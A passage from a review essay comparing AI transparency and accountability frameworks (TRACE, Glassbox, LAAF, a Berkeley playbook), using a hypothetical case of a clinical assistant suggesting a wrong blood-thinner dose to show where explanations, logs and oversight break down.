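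Pathak tried TRACE for a year on a neural network that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. The network's accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the share of decisions without an adequate explanation rose from 11% to 23%. If that is typical, an institution that monitors only accuracy could miss a serious decline in its ability to explain decisions.

The paper's own figures don't support its most striking claim, that TRACE predicted a failed audit six months ahead. Pathak reports that by week 26 the score was rising by 0.008 a week, but the table shows it rising from 0.17 to 0.20 over the next 13 weeks, or about 0.002 a week. On the day of the audit it was 0.23, still under the stated limit of 0.25. The network also wasn't a language model. Pathak leaves language models to future work, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers.

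### Moving the reasoning out of the language model

The Glassbox framework, from June 2026, uses a language model to read the documents but a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, to reach the decision. Experts decide what goes into the network, and a person affected by the result can challenge a particular part of it.

Leonelli illustrates this with an imaginary benefits claim. The language model processes the file and identifies the applicant as unemployed, but it also finds unclear signs of a regular income. The network flags that combination as suspicious, so the software runs the language model again to recheck evidence such as bank statements. This time it finds no income, and the network estimates an 87% chance that the applicant is eligible.

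The network shouldn't treat the language model's reading as certain. Leonelli suggests using it to shift the odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the network puts the chance that an applicant has an income at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The language model then reports an income, and such a report is six times as likely when the applicant has one as when the applicant doesn't. The new odds are 6 to 4, or 60%. Treating the report as a fact would have raised the chance to 100%. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has a sound way to get the number six from a language model's token probabilities.

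The example also shows why a readable calculation is useful. A reader can spot a possible inconsistency in a minute, which she couldn't do with a language model's weights. The network gives an 83% chance that the applicant has no income. If the law requires all four listed conditions, her chance of being eligible can't be higher than her chance of meeting the least certain one, so the 87% chance of eligibility is impossible. Either the network lets some people qualify without meeting a condition, or the numbers are only illustrative.

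A readable network can still give a wrong answer if the language model misreads the file. Leonelli warns that people may trust such an answer more because the steps look orderly. A benefits office would therefore need to test how well the language model extracts each fact, including facts that applicants express indirectly.

### Assigning responsibility

LAAF, from August 2026, divides responsibility into four layers. The developer must identify the model and document its training and tests. The company that builds the application must record the sources, settings and safeguards behind each answer. A named professional must review the answer and be able to reject it, and the institution using the system must handle audits, incidents and complaints. Each layer also needs records that let someone reconstruct a decision, a named person accountable for it, and monitoring after launch.

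LAAF comes closest to joining the model, interface and governance levels, but at the model level it mainly calls for documentation, such as a version number and test results. This can establish which model produced an answer but not why the model produced it.

*Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a playbook published by the University of California, Berkeley, is more practical. Its ten "plays" for managers include listing every AI system in use, setting stricter requirements for riskier ones, and giving users a way to complain. It also usefully distinguishes a model from the system around it. A hospital can document its own prompts, safeguards and tests even if the developer says little about the model.

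The playbook opens with a product manager whose health assistant has given a customer a confident but wrong answer. She wants to know why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. The plays could help her with prevention but not with finding out why the model gave that answer, and the playbook says it isn't a guide to interpretability research. It also lists chain-of-thought reasoning among the signals that can help users decide whether to trust an output. That advice is risky because such reasoning often leaves out a deciding factor.

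Google funded the playbook, and Microsoft supported some of the research behind it. The playbook's case studies include Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM. The case studies describe committees, training and policies that may help other firms, but they don't show that users made better decisions as a result.

| Proposal | Levels it covers | What it measures | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
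| Liao and Vaughan's roadmap | Model and interface, some governance | Nothing itself | A research agenda |
| LoBOX | Interface and governance | Nothing itself; it sets principles | A conceptual argument |
| TAXAL | Model and interface, some governance | Understanding, usefulness and faithfulness, using existing tests | Its authors' case studies |
| LLM-FACETS | Interface and governance | Support from sources, confidence and agreement between measures | Checks of its calculations and its authors' use cases |
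| Glassbox | All three, by moving the decision to a readable model | The probability of each condition | One imaginary benefits claim |
| LAAF | All three, but mainly documents at the model level | Proposed indicators, such as how often reviewers reject an answer | A literature review; no test in use |
| TRACE | Explanations of outputs, and governance | Share of decisions without an adequate explanation | One fraud-detection network, studied by its author |
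| Berkeley playbook | Interface and governance | Mostly left to each organisation | Examples from companies |

No independent test of any of these proposals in a working hospital, bank or public agency seems to exist yet.

### A wrong dose

Suppose a 78-year-old man needs a blood thinner. His kidneys have been getting worse, so he should take half the standard dose. His hospital uses an assistant that a software company built on a closed language model. The assistant suggests the standard dose, the doctor accepts it, and a few days later the patient has a serious bleed.

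The assistant had correctly told the doctor that the standard dose suited the patient's age and weight, and had linked to a guideline. But the model recommended that dose because of a line in an old referral letter, "continue standard dose", which the explanation didn't mention.

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe two checks that an application could run before showing such an answer. One is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate how much they vary:

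$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, *H* is about 0.80. The highest possible value for three groups is about 1.10, so 0.80 is a sign that the model may be making something up. The other check measures the share of an answer's claims that the guideline supports. If it supports three out of four, the score is 0.75, and an application that requires 0.85 would send the answer for review.

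Neither check would necessarily have helped this patient. The old letter is in the prompt every time, so all ten answers could recommend the standard dose, which would make *H* zero. The guideline recommends that dose for most people, so every claim in the answer could have support. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a question can't catch an error the model makes consistently.

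The doctor would have benefited from a warning that the suggestion depended on the letter and hardly at all on the latest kidney test. To produce that warning, someone would have had to change the letter and the test result in the prompt and check whether the suggestion changed. There is no accepted faithfulness score that the software could have displayed to show that the explanation left out the main cause.

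After the bleed, an auditor needs the exact prompt (including the letter), the model version, the retrieved documents, the text on the screen and the doctor's response. With these, the hospital could remove the line from the letter and run the case again several times, if the same model version is still available. If the hospital kept only the signed prescription, its records would show only that a doctor prescribed too much. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording how a system produced an individual output.

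The hospital might also want the developer to examine the model's activations, or let an independent researcher do so. It generally has no right to require either. It can change the prompt, remove old letters or choose another supplier, but it can't order the developer to fix the model. According to LAAF, accountability most often fails at this boundary between the application and the developer.

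| Where evidence must pass | What should pass | Why it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to the doctor's screen | Which facts changed the suggestion, and how reliable that account is | There is no agreed faithfulness score, and nobody ran the test |
| From the screen to the auditor | The prompt, sources, model version, displayed text and doctor's response | The hospital kept no log, or kept only the prescription |
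| From the auditor to the developer | The error, its likely cause and a request for a correction | The hospital has no right of access and can't compel a change |

A framework like LAAF would help most with the log. TAXAL would help identify the doctor's need for a causal explanation, but couldn't supply one. A readable dosing rule, similar in spirit to Glassbox, could block the standard dose whenever the latest kidney result was too low or missing. This might have prevented the bleed if the software had extracted that result correctly, and the hospital wouldn't need a Bayesian network to do it.

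### The gaps in accountability research

The review behind LAAF started with 4,512 records and kept 122 studies. It found four persistent gaps. The most obvious one in this case is that researchers often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person should do. The hospital had one, but she also needed the kidney result beside the suggestion, time to check it, and clear authority to reject the dose.

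Researchers also lack shared measures of accountability. Chaturvedi and colleagues list eight public benchmarks and other resources, but none measures whether reviewers examine answers properly or whether an incident leads to a lasting change. The resources measure things like false statements, bias and security, which are easier to test without watching people at work.

LAAF suggests recording how often reviewers reject the model's answers and how long they take. These figures would be easy to misread, because a 2% rejection rate could mean that the model is excellent or that doctors are approving nearly everything without looking. A hospital could check by adding 50 wrong doses to a set of simulated cases. If doctors stopped 30, the hospital would know that its review caught about 60% of such errors, at least without the pressure of a real ward.

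Technical and governance researchers still rarely build on each other's work, and few studies test whether any of these measures prevent harm. The methods closest to the model, such as retrieving documents and logging outputs, are the most developed. There is less evidence on human oversight and monitoring after launch, where legal duties are most specific. Researchers write least about what happens after a failure, such as investigation, correction and compensation.

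These findings are plausible, but the review covered only work in English, and its main search was limited to five databases of peer-reviewed papers. LAAF is the only framework that meets all seven criteria in a table comparing governance frameworks, but its developers chose the criteria and did the scoring. They acknowledge that LAAF is a synthesis that nobody has validated. Both LAAF and TRACE give 2 August 2026 as the date the EU's high-risk duties began, so a hospital that used either as a legal guide would miss the postponement.

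LAAF also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. An agent that orders drugs by itself may place the order before a doctor can intervene. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest such systems would need limits set in advance and ways to interrupt or reverse their actions. A drug order is easy to reverse while the drug is still in the pharmacy, but not after the patient has taken it.

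Even a good framework would leave some conflicts unresolved. The log needed to explain a wrong dose contains the patient's medical history, so keeping it creates a privacy risk. Careful review also takes some of the time the software was supposed to save.

### One standard or several?

The best argument for a common standard is that evidence gets lost when each organisation measures something different. Suppose a developer reports that 1% of its model's answers contain a serious error, while a hospital wants to know how many patients will be affected. If the model gives 20 answers during each patient's stay and the errors are independent, the share of patients with at least one is:

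$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

That is 18% of patients, which sounds very different from 1% of answers. Common definitions would help the hospital notice this before buying the product, and would also help small hospitals that can't afford to design their own tests. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that EU law, the US standards agency's voluntary framework and the international standard for managing AI have similar requirements, so one set of records could serve several purposes. They note that nobody has measured how much work this would save.

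Smith and colleagues argue against a single standard because a general-purpose technology has too many users and uses for one standard to serve them all. They think any attempt would probably favour the most powerful group, such as the people who build AI, and could make the problem look solved when most users had gained little. In their survey, the information people considered important depended on the task as well as the person. For example, 56% of builders put at least one governance feature in their top three when judging an answer, compared with 77% when choosing a model.

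Their concern about power is reasonable. They point out that recent transparency rules in the EU and California focus on telling people when they are dealing with AI. About a third of the policymakers in the survey considered this a priority, but only 13–15% of end-users and builders did. Under a standard written mainly by policymakers, patients could easily learn only that they are dealing with AI, when they wanted to know whether its answer was right.

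But the survey doesn't test what a single standard would do. End-users already get less of what they want than builders do, and that is without a common standard, so keeping the current mix of practices won't necessarily protect them. A standard could even help if it required companies to provide things that patients need and wouldn't otherwise get, though whether it did would depend largely on who wrote it.

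A middle position is to share the measurements but present them differently. Smith and colleagues recommend something close to this, giving different groups similar information in forms they can use. The Berkeley playbook, by two of the same researchers, also calls for standards on disclosure, documentation, explanations for users and ways to challenge decisions. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, since someone can oppose a single uniform standard and still support other standards.

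Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on 400 cases of patients with poor kidney function and finds a wrong dose in 12 of them, or 3%. It could show doctors a warning to check the latest kidney result whenever such a patient's record is open. It could tell patients plainly that software suggested the dose and that they can ask for a second check. It could give the auditor all 400 cases, the model version and the date. If someone later finds a mistake in the test, the hospital can correct the warning, the statement to patients and the auditor's records.

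People would still have to agree on what to measure, and a powerful company could influence that choice too. If the error rate is 3% for patients with poor kidney function, who make up 5% of cases, and 0.2% for everyone else, the overall rate is only 0.34%, and a supplier would probably prefer to report that figure. Patients and doctors should therefore help decide which errors and which groups the standard covers, not just how a screen presents the results.

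This approach could work now for error rates, sources and logs, but not yet for faithfulness, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. If a standard form asked for a "faithfulness score", suppliers might report how often documents support the model's claims, and the assistant that suggested the wrong dose could have scored 100% on that measure.
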